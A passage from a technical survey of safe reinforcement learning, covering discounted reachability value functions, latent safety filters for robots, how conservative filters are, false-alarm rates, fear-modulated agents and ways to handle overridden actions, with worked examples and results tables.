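Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem with a discount factor:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\big\{\,\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\,\big\}.$$

*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma$ it ends now, and only the present margin counts. This equation is a contraction. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the wrong estimate of −1 for cell A rises to $0.1 \times 4 - 0.9 = -0.5$ after one update and to −0.05 after two, and it converges to 4.

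The discount also moves the boundary between safe and dangerous states. From the icy cells C and D, the vehicle always slides over the cliff at E.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin $\ell$ | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Exact value | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Discounted value, $\gamma = 0.9$ | −0.52 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Discounted value, $\gamma = 0.7$ | 0.32 | −0.4 | −1 |

With $\gamma = 0.7$, the value at D is $0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 = -0.4$, and at C it is $0.3 \times 2 - 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.32$. The positive value marks C as safe, although the fall is certain.

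The discounted value can be too high but never too low, because each update mixes in the present margin, which is never smaller than the exact value. The error grows with the number of steps before the failure. If the vehicle slides for $n$ steps with a margin of 1 before reaching a margin of −1, its discounted value is $1 - 2\gamma^n$. The slide therefore looks safe when the failure is at least seven steps away with $\gamma = 0.9$, and at least 69 steps away with $\gamma = 0.99$.

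Engineers can raise $\gamma$ towards 1 during training, but this weakens the contraction. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a round of updates is guaranteed to remove only 1 per cent of the largest error. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a discounted equation for the values of individual actions and proves that this equation is a contraction and approaches the exact equation as $\gamma \to 1$.

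The bias reverses if the agent also has to reach a goal. Hsu and colleagues derived a discounted equation for this case and proved that, for every $\gamma$, it accepts only states from which the agent can reach the goal without failing. An episode that ends before the agent arrives now counts against the agent, whereas the equation for safety alone counts an early end as survival.

### New operators in 2026

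El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount the future margin instead of mixing in the present one. For an agent that has to avoid failure, a simplified version with one time step per update is

$$V(s) = \min\big\{\,\ell(s),\ \gamma \max_a V(s')\,\big\}.$$

A margin that lies $t$ steps ahead now counts as $\gamma^t \ell(s_t)$. Multiplying by $\gamma^t$ shrinks the margin without changing its sign. With $\gamma = 0.7$, D gets −0.7 and C gets −0.49, so both are correctly negative. El-Hajj and colleagues proved that their operator is a contraction with a single solution, and that this solution has the same sign as the solution to the undiscounted problem for any discount rate. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) obtains an exact boundary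 differently, using a cost that accumulates along the trajectory.

Discounting the margins keeps the signs exact, but it shrinks positive margins as well as negative ones, so the smallest discounted margin is zero in any state from which the agent can stay safe forever. Cells A and B, with exact values of 4 and 3, both get 0, and the function no longer distinguishes a comfortable state from a barely safe one. Distant failures also become hard to detect. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a failure margin of −1, an unavoidable failure 300 steps away has a value of about −0.05, and a network with errors of that size could classify the state as safe.

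The experiments used two textbook systems with known dynamics, a point mass that must reach a target and a car that drives at constant speed and must steer around an obstacle. Small neural networks learned values close to those of a conventional solver, and for the car the boundary also matched the undiscounted boundary. The point mass has no boundary to compare, because it can reach its target from anywhere. El-Hajj and colleagues leave open whether training always converges, since fitting a network after each update can destroy the contraction.

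*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses slow learning as well as the distortion. If a robot falls 50 steps after a push, one-step updates need about 50 rounds to propagate that failure back to the push. The method instead looks ahead a random number of steps $n$, averaging $1/(1-\lambda)$, and takes the smallest margin over those steps. It includes the estimated value of the last state only with probability $\delta^n$. Any $\delta$ below 1 makes the update a contraction, and the solution becomes exact as $\lambda$ approaches 1, so the designer no longer has to trade stability against accuracy with a single parameter.

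Tests of the learned function used a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk on flat or rough ground or avoid thrown balls. The table gives the share of states that the function rated as safe although a failure followed.

| Method | Flat ground | Rough ground | Thrown balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted equation of 2019 | 49.3% | 59.7% | 60.5% |
| λ-Reachability, $\lambda = 0$ | 47.4% | 60.2% | 59.6% |
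| λ-Reachability, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 0.2% | 6.5% | 6.1% |

With $\lambda = 0$, the method looks only one step ahead and does about as badly as the 2019 equation, even though it does not mix in the present margin. With only 2,000 training steps, slow propagation was therefore probably a bigger problem here than the shifted boundary. On recordings from a real robot, the error rates with $\lambda = 0.99$ were 20 per cent for walking and 31 per cent for thrown balls, compared with 45 and 72 per cent for the 2019 equation. The method evaluates a fixed policy, so a negative value means that this policy will fail, but a better one might still recover.

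*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, by Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), has a different purpose: to combine task and safety in one value. Leaving out disturbances, the equation is

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r,\ K\ell\} + \gamma\min\Big\{\,r + \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],\ Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\Big\}.$$

$Q_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety value of the agent's current policy, and $K$ scales the margins to the size of the rewards. The second minimum caps an action's value at its safety value, so a high return cannot make up for a negative safety value. The agent learns both functions together and needs no separate filter.

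For problems small enough to store the learned values in a table, Rao and colleagues prove that learning converges to the best return available to any policy that always stays safe. The proof assumes that $Q_{\text{safe}}$ is negative for actions that can take the agent out of the safe set, that learning settles close enough to a safe solution, and that $K$ is large enough. If rewards are at most 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and the smallest safety value of the relevant safe policies is 0.1, $K$ must be at least 1,010.

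This last assumption matters because $Q_{\text{safe}}$ comes from the discounted equation of 2019. With $\gamma = 0.7$, driving from B onto the ice has a safety value of $0.3 \times 3 + 0.7 \times 0.32 \approx 1.1$, and multiplying every margin by $K$ does not change the sign of that value. The unified operator therefore relies on the distortion being small and does not remove it.

The neural-network version, JointSAC, did well in 11 simulated control tasks in which an adversary disturbed the agent. The table gives the average reward and cost per episode for four of these tasks.

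| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,170 / 0.00 | 1,074 / 0.97 | 755 / 0.40 |
| Walker | 2,870 / 0.00 | 973 / 0.00 | 3,963 / 0.25 | 701 / 0.27 |
| Half-cheetah with a speed limit | 1,783 / 0.00 | 986 / 0.01 | 2,214 / 152.87 | 2,256 / 0.15 |
| Walker with a speed limit | 2,057 / 0.02 | 576 / 0.21 | 1,178 / 1.52 | 433 / 0.60 |

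JointSAC's average cost never exceeded 0.03, and it earned more reward than the safety filter in 10 of the 11 tasks. These figures are for trained agents, and nothing in the method keeps the agent safe while it is still learning.

### A margin or a probability

A reachability value can indicate more danger than a safety critic does, or less. Take the car at 10 m/s again, and suppose its brakes deliver between 4 and 5 m/s² and are at their weakest on one day in a hundred.

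| Situation | Reachability value | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Novice driver, 15 m from the wall | 2.5 m | at least 0.2 |
| Expert driver, 11 m from the wall | −1.5 m | about 0.01 |

The novice forgets to brake one time in five, but braking now will stop the car in time. The expert almost never forgets, but will hit the wall if the brakes are weak. A critic with a threshold of 0.1 stops the novice and lets the expert drive on, while a reachability filter stops the expert and lets the novice drive on.

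The reachability value suits a filter that has its own fallback policy. The novice's forgetfulness does no harm if the filter can still brake at 12.5 metres, so intervening earlier would only restrict the driver. The probability suits an operator who accepts some risk and does not want to plan for the worst brakes every day. It also needs less information, because a critic can learn it from a record of which episodes failed, while a reachability value needs a margin for every state.

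### Latent safety filters

For many failures, nobody can write down such a margin. A robot lifting an open bag of sweets may spill them, for example, but no simple formula gives the distance to a spill. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces a latent safety filter, whose margin, dynamics and reachability value are learned from camera images. Building the filter takes four steps.

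1. **Train a world model.** An encoder compresses each camera image into a latent state $z$, a list of numbers. A transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The training data have to include failures as well as successes, so that the model can predict both.
2. **Train a failure classifier.** People or a simulator label the recorded images as safe or failed. A small network $\ell_\mu(z)$ learns to output a positive number for safe images and a negative one for failures. This number replaces the hand-written margin.
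3. **Learn the value and the fallback policy in imagination.** Starting from a recorded image, the algorithm tries out actions inside the world model and learns from the 2019 equation, with $\ell_\mu$ as the margin and the average over predicted next states. It also learns a fallback policy that picks the action with the highest value. The robot does not have to spill anything new at this stage.
4. **Switch at runtime.** Before each action, the world model predicts the next latent state $\hat z'$. If $V(\hat z')$ is above a threshold $\epsilon$, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

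The average in the third step makes the filter less strict than worst-case reachability, since a rare bad outcome barely lowers the value. Nakamura and colleagues mention that using the worst of several sampled outcomes instead would make the filter more cautious. The classifier also determines what counts as failure. If the owner decides that the robot must also avoid creasing the bag, somebody has to label images of creased bags, and the algorithm has to learn a new value function.

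The first test was simple enough to solve exactly on a grid. A simulated car drove at constant speed and had to avoid a round obstacle. The latent filter received only an image and the car's heading, and its world model learned from 2,000 runs with random steering. The filter classified 97.6 per cent of states correctly, compared with 98.0 per cent for a learned value function that had the true position and dynamics. Of 250 starting states from which the car could stay safe, the latent fallback policy kept it safe in 240 and the version with full information in 246. These results used a world model with good coverage. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid a collision.

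A simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a rule against contact would not have worked. In one recorded failure of 28 steps, the classifier flagged only the last image, after the red blocks had fallen. The value function flagged danger at step 14, when they began to tip.

Nakamura and colleagues compared the filter with an unfiltered agent penalized for toppling blocks and with a SQRL safety critic that used the same world model and classifier. Each method had 50 attempts.

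| Method | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Because the world model and classifier were the same, this is a fairly direct comparison of a reachability value with a failure probability. The critic was very sensitive to its threshold. The difference in safety is less certain, since blocks toppled in 10 of 50 attempts (20 per cent) and 14 of 50 (28 per cent), and that difference could be due to chance. The filter still allowed a failure in one attempt out of five.

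In the last test, a real robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling them. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings: 1,000 with random actions, 150 in which a person picked up the bag without spilling and 150 with spills. The researchers labelled the spills by hand. A person then controlled the arm remotely with the filter on. The filter stopped the movement when the person pulled the bag up sharply by its closed end, slowed the arm when the person swung the bag from side to side, and did not interfere when the person held the bag by its open end.

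The same filter was then tested on two policies trained to imitate people. One had learned from careful demonstrations, and the other had learned to lift the bag by its closed end, from demonstrations in which the opening was sealed. Over 15 runs, the filter reduced the second policy's spills by 63.6 per cent, which corresponds to a drop from 11 runs with a spill to four. Without the filter, this policy often spilled about 85 per cent of the bag's contents, whereas with it only one spill reached 5 per cent. The careful policy spilled a single sweet in 15 runs, with or without the filter.

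### What remains of the guarantee

With an exact reachability value, every state rated safe has an action that leads to another state rated safe, but a fitted value may lack this property. The network can rate a state as safe even though every action from it leads to danger, and the filter then detects the danger one step too late.

The safety guarantee would hold again if the estimate were never more than $e$ above the exact value, the filter intervened before the estimate fell below $e$, and the fallback policy took the safest action. The thresholds of 0.4 and 0.3 that Nakamura and colleagues used with the blocks and the Skittles serve as $e$, but no known limit on the error supports them.

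The contraction property can be used to calculate such a limit. If one more update would change no value by more than $\rho$, the estimate is within $\rho/(1-\gamma)$ of the solution. With $\rho = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 1, as large as the whole margin on cell D. The change would also have to be checked in every state, which is impossible for camera images. Even then, with the 2019 equation, the limit applies to the discounted solution, which may itself give a dangerous state a safe value.

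Nakamura and colleagues point out that even with a perfectly solved value function, a latent filter's assurance would hold only relative to the data used to train its world model and classifier. If the world model's training data include no examples of a bag tearing, the filter cannot protect against tearing.

Hsu and colleagues restore a safety guarantee by adding a supervisor to the learned policy. The supervisor uses a model of the dynamics to predict the consequences of the policy's actions and overrides them if necessary, much like a predictive safety filter. Because the guarantee comes from the model, a poor value function can reduce performance but not safety. This works for a vehicle with known equations of motion, but nobody has such equations for a soft bag of sweets.

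## Conservatism: how much safe behaviour each method forbids

Any filter can prevent failures by forbidding nearly everything, so a low failure rate means little until we know how much safe behaviour the filter forbids. One possible advantage of a learned danger function is that it forbids less safe behaviour than the older methods.

### Measuring conservatism

Suppose the operator tolerates a failure probability of $\delta$. Call an action *permissible* if the agent can still keep its failure probability within $\delta$ after taking it. With $\delta = 0$, the permissible actions are those that keep the agent inside the largest possible safe set. The conservatism of a filter is its false-alarm rate over these actions:

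$$f = \Pr(\text{the filter rejects } a \mid a \text{ is permissible}).$$

The *intervention rate* also counts the rejections that were justified. If a share $p$ of the proposed actions is not permissible, and the filter catches a share $h$ of those, it intervenes on a share

$$I = p\,h + (1-p)\,f$$

of all steps. A perfect filter intervenes on 30 per cent of steps if a reckless driver proposes something dangerous 30 per cent of the time, and none of those interventions is a false alarm. Now take a careful driver who proposes something dangerous once in a thousand steps, and a filter that also rejects 5 per cent of safe actions. It intervenes on only about 5 per cent of steps, yet it is the conservative one.

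*Lost return* depends on where false alarms occur. A false alarm at the only doorway to the loading bay can make a delivery robot fail its whole task, while a thousand false alarms in a corner it never needs to enter have no effect on its return. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a perfect filter, one that intervenes only when an action would leave the largest safe set, doesn't have to reduce return below that of the best policy that never fails. An agent that trains and runs behind such a filter can match that policy in the long run, however often the filter corrects it. It still can't earn return that requires risking failure.

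Some real filters, though imperfect, seem permissive enough for an agent to perform well. Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a filter that checked whether the car could still stop. The car had no violations in five runs per task, and its final return matched or exceeded that of an unfiltered agent.

Conservatism is also different from a low risk tolerance $\delta$, which the operator chooses. If the operator tolerates no failures, the filter should block an action with a 1 per cent risk of failure.

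The share of safe actions refused and the share of episodes interrupted can rank filters differently. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, trained filters for a simulated ball in a maze. On recorded random actions, a filter that received the full state refused 25.9 per cent of the safe ones, and a filter that used a code learned from camera images refused 19.4 per cent. When a planner steered the ball, the order reversed, with the full-state filter braking in 50 per cent of the episodes with a reachable goal and the camera-based filter in 57 per cent. A planner proposes different actions from a random policy, and an episode is counted even if the filter brakes only once.

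### The two routes again

The delivery robot's short route has an expected return of 10 and a failure probability of 0.2. Its long route has a return of 6 and no risk. The table shows what each method does when the operator limits the failure probability to 0.1 and the choice of route is treated as a single action.

| Method | Route | Return | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty below 20 per failure | Short | 10 | 0.2 |
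| Fixed penalty above 20 per failure | Long | 6 | 0 |
| Limit on expected cost | Each half the time | 8 | 0.1 |
| Exploration from a known safe set | Long | 6 | 0 |
| Worst-case shield or reachability filter | Long | 6 | 0 |
| Probabilistic shield, threshold 0.1 | Long | 6 | 0 |
| Shield with a risk budget of 0.1 | Each half the time | 8 | 0.1 |
| Learned function, short route scored at 0.2 | Long | 6 | 0 |
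| Learned function, short route scored at 0.08 | Short | 10 | 0.2 |

If the operator meant the limit to hold for every trip, only the long route is allowed, and the methods that keep to it are not conservative. If the limit is an average over many trips, those methods give up a return of 2 that the operator would have allowed.

The learned function with the score of 0.08 underestimates the risk of the short route, which is 0.2. In a thousand trips the robot fails about 200 times, twice as often as the operator accepts. Yet the function looks like the best method in the table by intervention rate and return, because it never intervenes and has the highest return. A robot could arrive at the same score from too little data. If it had failed twice in 25 trips, it would estimate the risk at 0.08, and with a true risk of 0.2 it has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing two failures or fewer. Even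 a perfectly trained safety critic gives this score if its discount factor is 0.95 and the hazard lies 18 steps along the route.

An overestimate of risk produces a false alarm. If the function scored the long route at 0.12 and the short one at 0.2, the filter would reject both. A mask that falls back on the least risky action would still send the robot along the long route, at no loss, but a fallback policy that parks the robot would lose the entire return of 6. Srinivasan and colleagues saw an intermediate loss in their SQRL experiments. When no sampled action passed the threshold, taking the least risky one usually steadied the robot but limited the reward it could collect for the rest of the episode.

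### Why learned functions might forbid less

The argument that learned danger functions are less conservative has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Methods based on a model over-approximate danger, because they guard against everything the model allows.
2. A learned estimate tracks typical risk, because it comes from what actually happened.
3. Therefore a learned function forbids less.

Premise 1 is true of robust methods with wide bounds. The rule designed for weak brakes keeps the car more than 11 metres from the wall, although on most days the car could stop from 11 metres. This excess caution comes from the wide bounds, not from the use of a model. If the model is exact and the operator tolerates no failures, a reachability filter raises no false alarms. A probabilistic shield weighs events by their likelihood, as a critic does.

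Premise 2 holds for a critic trained on the outcomes of the current policy, but several common practices violate it. Data from earlier, less safe policies make a critic overestimate danger, which is why SQRL trains its critic on recent, masked behaviour.

Danger labels can also cover recoverable states. Intrinsic fear labels every state within a fixed number of steps before a catastrophe as dangerous. Lipton and colleagues set this number to 20 in Cart-Pole, though the pole was known to be past saving only in about the last five steps. A good agent might therefore have recovered from as many as 15 of the 20 states labelled before each fall.

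Training on equal numbers of dangerous and safe examples makes this worse if somebody uses the fear model as a filter. Let $\pi_0$ be the share of all visited states that precede a catastrophe, and $q$ the true share for one particular state. With balanced examples, an ideal classifier gives that state a score $F$ with

$$\frac{F}{1-F} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}.$$

The score reaches 0.5 when $q = \pi_0$, so a filter with the natural-looking threshold of 0.5 would reject every state that is riskier than average, however small the average risk is.

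Some critics overestimate danger on purpose. Bharadhwaj and colleagues, who inflate the estimates for untried actions, found that stricter limits led to fewer failures but slower learning. Their convergence theorem predicts the direction of this effect, though hardly its size. The term that slows learning contains the factor

$$K \le (1-\chi) + \frac{4\sqrt{2\delta_{\text{KL}}}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

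where $\chi$ is the tolerated failure probability and $\delta_{\text{KL}}$ limits the size of each policy update. With $\delta_{\text{KL}} = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the second part is about 5,600, so lowering $\chi$ from 0.1 to 0 changes the bound by less than a fiftieth of one per cent.

Even where both premises hold, the conclusion needs care, because the two methods may be accepting different risks. A critic that lets the car drive on at 11 metres, on the grounds that the brakes are rarely weak, gives the driver more freedom only by accepting a 1 per cent chance of a crash. An operator who accepts that risk could set a probabilistic shield to allow it too. A fair comparison lets each filter miss the same share of dangerous actions, then counts the safe actions each refuses.

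### Conservatism forced by the representation

Mootz and colleagues made this kind of comparison for latent safety filters, which judge an action from a compressed code of what the robot observes. If the code leaves out an obstacle, a safe situation and a dangerous one can have the same code. To catch nearly all the dangers, the filter must then block the safe actions too.

To measure the effect, they label each recorded action as safe or as a hazard and sort the actions into *cells* of similar codes and similar actions. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. If one cell holds 90 safe actions and one hazard, and another holds 10 safe actions and no hazard, the overlap is 90 per cent. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard has to refuse the whole first cell, so the overlap is the minimum share of safe actions it must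 refuse.

In the experiment, a planner steered a ball through a U-shaped maze with a block at a random position. The block was visible only in the camera images, while the ball's position and speed also came from sensors. Each action consisted of five pushes, and if an action was refused, the ball braked instead. An action counted as hazardous if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that followed.

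The three designs use the safety labels to train different components. The first trains a classifier on the world model's existing latent code. The second also uses the labels to train the world model itself. The third trains a separate, much smaller encoder on the labels alone, and its code has 20 numbers instead of 192.

The researchers allowed each filter to miss 2 per cent of hazards. To set its threshold, they took one hazard from each of 598 held-out episodes and used the 11th lowest danger score. If a new hazard comes from the same distribution, the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 11 in 599, or 1.8 per cent.

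| Code used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model, trained without labels | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model, trained with labels | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals, but 37 per cent of all episodes ended against a wall and 11 per cent against the block. The separate encoder, used with the classifier that refuses 19.4 per cent of safe actions, cut these figures to 6 and 1 per cent. All three filters missed about 2 per cent of hazards overall, but this overall rate does not show how badly the two world-model codes did on hazards caused by the block.

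The overlap depends on the size of the cells. For the separate encoder, it rises to 52–54 per cent with half as many code clusters and falls to 37 per cent with twice as many, but this encoder has the lowest overlap of the three designs in both cases. The advantage in refusals disappears when the filters are allowed to miss 20 per cent of hazards, since all three then refuse about 4 per cent of safe actions.

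The same kind of classifier still refused 25.9 per cent of safe actions when it received the full state, which contains everything relevant, so missing information does not explain all the refusals. It had probably not learned to use the information well. The labels came from simulating each action and the braking after it, so a filter that could run this exact simulation before acting would refuse no safe action and miss no hazard. In this maze, a good model would therefore be less conservative than every learned filter. The results come from one environment and one world model.

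### When nearly every alarm is false

Danger is usually much rarer than in that maze, where random actions made 16.8 per cent of the recorded steps hazards. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 95 per cent of dangerous actions and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of safe ones. Out of 100,000 actions:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
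| Safe | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

The share of alarms that are false is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,f}{(1-p)\,f + p\,h} = \frac{4{,}995}{5{,}090} \approx 98\%.$$

At ten actions per second, this detector would raise an alarm every two seconds on average, although a dangerous action comes up only once every 100 seconds. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent for half of its alarms to be correct. At the maze's hazard rate of 16.8 per cent, only 21 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be false. A benchmark with many hazards can therefore make a filter look far more precise than it will be in deployment.

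The arithmetic applies to shields as well as learned functions, unless the false-alarm rate is exactly zero. As an agent learns to avoid danger, it proposes fewer dangerous actions while the filter's false alarms continue, so a larger share of the alarms are false. Whether this matters depends on what an alarm does. A slight steering correction every two seconds may be tolerable, but calling a human supervisor that often is not, because the supervisor would soon stop answering.

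A designer can limit false alarms directly. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) does this for language models with a filter that removes a proposed token (a word or part of a word) when the predicted safety of the answer drops below a threshold. An intervention is a false alarm if the answer would have been safe anyway. The method sets the threshold on held-out safe answers to limit the share of safe answers that the filter changes. This is much stricter than limiting the share of steps with false alarms. If a filter raised false alarms independently on 5 per cent of steps, it would interfere at least once in 99.4 per cent of safe episodes of 100 steps. With a lower limit, the filter usually prevents fewer unsafe answers.

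### Fear that fades with experience

A fixed threshold is equally cautious on the first day and the thousandth. Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, studied an alternative modelled on Pavlovian fear, the automatic urge to withdraw from something associated with pain. Their agent learns the value of actions in the usual way, and separately learns how much pain $V_{\text{fear}}(s)$ to expect in each state. Its preference for an action is

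$$(1-\omega)\,\big[Q(s,a) - V(s)\big] + \omega\,V_{\text{fear}}(s)\,\mathbb{1}(a \text{ is a withdrawal}),$$

where $\omega$ sets the influence of fear. In the flexible version, $\omega$ is proportional to a running average of the agent's recent prediction errors, up to a maximum of 1. Fear is strong while outcomes are surprising and weakens as they become predictable. (The walking-robot filter by Ju and colleagues does the opposite and corrects less when its networks disagree.)

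In a grid world with painful cells, the researchers compared fixed weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with the flexible weight over 1,000 episodes. Of the fixed weights, 0.5 led to the least pain, but the agent needed many more steps to reach the goal. With 0.9, the agent neglected the goal and did badly on both pain and steps. The agent with the flexible weight was almost as safe as the one with 0.5 and much faster. Its weight settled at 0.42 instead of zero because one move in ten went astray at random, so some surprise always remained.

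Two other mazes show how a fixed fear leads to over-avoidance. In a T-shaped maze, the left arm held a reward of 0.1 and the right arm held a reward of 1 behind a painful patch with a penalty of at least 0.5. An agent without fear chose the two arms about equally often. With higher fixed fear weights, the agent visited the right arm less and its value estimates there stayed low, which further discouraged visits. In a maze with three routes, raising the fear weight reduced pain up to a weight of 0.7. Above that, the agent could suffer more pain and take more steps, because it wandered in the safe cells while random slips repeatedly pushed it into painful ones.

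Mahajan and colleagues tuned the flexible rule separately for each maze, so the simulations show that a good setting exists but don't show that an agent would find it. They also looked for the same pattern in 28 people, who touched or drew back from virtual jellyfish to avoid electric shocks. A model with flexible fear fitted their choices and reaction times better than one with fixed fear, but simpler measures of behaviour showed no significant effect.

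*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) tested a fear threshold on an agent that had to walk along a simulated pavement to a goal. Stepping into the road ended the episode without a penalty. Before training, a memory network learned from 38 short image sequences of an agent approaching the danger and 38 harmless ones. During training, the agent received a negative reward whenever the resemblance between its last few images and the dangerous sequences exceeded the threshold, so a lower threshold meant more fear. Episodes lasted at most 150 steps.

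| Agent | Average episode length | Highest reward for the task |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 61 | 0.028 |
| Threshold 0.25 | 129 | 0.057 |
| Threshold 0.60 | 135 | 0.026 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 108 | 0.082 |

With the lowest threshold, the agent survived longer than the fearless one but avoided anything resembling the danger and seldom reached the goal. Sanchez and colleagues compare this behaviour with generalised anxiety disorder. But the trend is uneven, since the middle threshold produced the longest episodes and the lowest reward of the three. None of the agents really solved the task. An earlier method that started from a known good policy averaged 0.77 on it.

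The agent whose danger function used single images was the worst at staying alive. It received a small penalty at every step, wherever it was, so the quickest way to stop the penalties was to walk into the road.

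## Sample efficiency and the failures spent on learning

A filter that forbids very little can still take a lot of data and many failures to obtain. Claims of "efficiency" often fail to distinguish three quantities: the steps the agent needs to learn its task, the failures it commits during those steps, and the data and failures that went into the model or danger function beforehand.

The simulated car that Oh and colleagues trained in Safety-Gymnasium had no violations in 100,000 steps on one task and 150,000 on the other. But its filter relied on a fallback policy that had already learned by trial and error in a simulator, and the count excludes crashes from that earlier training. Those crashes were harmless because they were simulated, but crashes from training the fallback policy on a physical car would have to be counted. Other methods also have failures that the headline figure leaves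 out: SQRL has failures during pre-training, Recovery RL starts from recorded violations, and the Gaussian process shield allows some violations before its model is calibrated.

Training a danger function in advance can reduce total failures if several tasks share it. Oh and colleagues point out that one filter can serve any number of tasks, provided that the dynamics and the failure states stay the same. Suppose training the function takes 300 failures and then cuts the failures per task from 100 to 10. The total after three tasks is 330 failures with the function and 300 without it, but after four tasks it is 340 with the function and 400 without it. A shield computed from known equations requires no failures, but someone has to write and check the model.

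### Why blocking actions can speed up learning or slow it down

Suppose a robot must survive 20 steps to reach a reward, and at each step one of its four actions is fatal. If it chooses actions at random, it survives about once in 315 attempts. With a shield that blocks the fatal action, it survives every time, so it gathers experience of the later steps from the start.

The filter speeds up learning less when the task rarely rewards dangerous behavior. In Oh and colleagues' first task, a car drove to a goal among pillars, and the shortest route was often safe, so the filter made little difference to learning speed. In the second task, the car earned more by driving fast around a circle inside a square of walls. Unfiltered agents crashed more as they drove faster, and the filtered agent learned much sooner. CPO, which only limits expected cost, needed far more steps than the other methods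 on both tasks and had the most violations on the first.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) also reports faster learning for a drifting car. Early in training, the filter changed the planned path heavily, and episodes still ended prematurely because the car strayed too far sideways. Later, the agent proposed smoother paths that needed less correction.

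Blocking can also hide information from the agent. Suppose steering angles of up to 10 degrees are safe, and the filter reduces anything larger to 10. An agent that proposes 15, 30 or 45 degrees gets the same movement and reward each time. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). The agent's value estimate should be flat beyond 10 degrees, so the agent can't tell from those proposals that the best angle might be 5.

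The learning algorithm may also credit the wrong action, a problem that also arises with barrier filters and Recovery RL. If the filter turns the car away from a wall and the algorithm credits the action the agent proposed, the agent learns that driving at walls works well, which is true only while the filter is on.

### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues sort provably safe methods by how they deal with an unsafe action. *Action replacement* substitutes a safe action, either chosen at random or supplied by a fallback controller. *Action projection* substitutes the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed, as a barrier filter does. *Action masking* lets the agent choose only among safe actions.

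The way unsafe actions are replaced affects what the agent explores. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1, only those between −0.5 and 0.5 are safe, and an untrained agent proposes every action equally often. Half of its proposals are unsafe. Projection replaces each of these with the nearest safe action, so the agent executes exactly −0.5 a quarter of the time and exactly 0.5 another quarter. Random replacement spreads them evenly over the safe range.

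Masking is simple if the actions form a short list, because the algorithm can check each one. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues squeeze the whole range into the safe one:

$$\tilde a = (a - a_{\min})\,\frac{a^{\text{safe}}_{\max} - a^{\text{safe}}_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}} + a^{\text{safe}}_{\min}.$$

In the example, this halves every action. With several action variables, the formula requires the safe actions to form a box with the same centre as the box of all actions. Real safe sets seldom have that shape, so the method discards the safe actions outside the largest such box that fits inside the set.

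### Four ways to record an overridden step

After an intervention, the algorithm has to store the step for learning. Suppose a robot proposes turning left into a wall, the filter sends it straight on, and the robot earns a reward of 1. The algorithm can record this step in four ways, all of which include the state the robot actually reached. The records differ in the action and the reward, with a penalty of 0.5 in this example for needing a correction.

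| Record | Stored action | Stored reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Left | 1 |
| Penalty | Left | 0.5 |
| Safe action | Straight on | 1 |
| Both | Left; straight on, as a second entry | 0.5; 1 |

In the naive record, the filter is part of the environment, as it is in the agent's experience. The safe-action record describes the physics correctly but contains no evidence against turning left.

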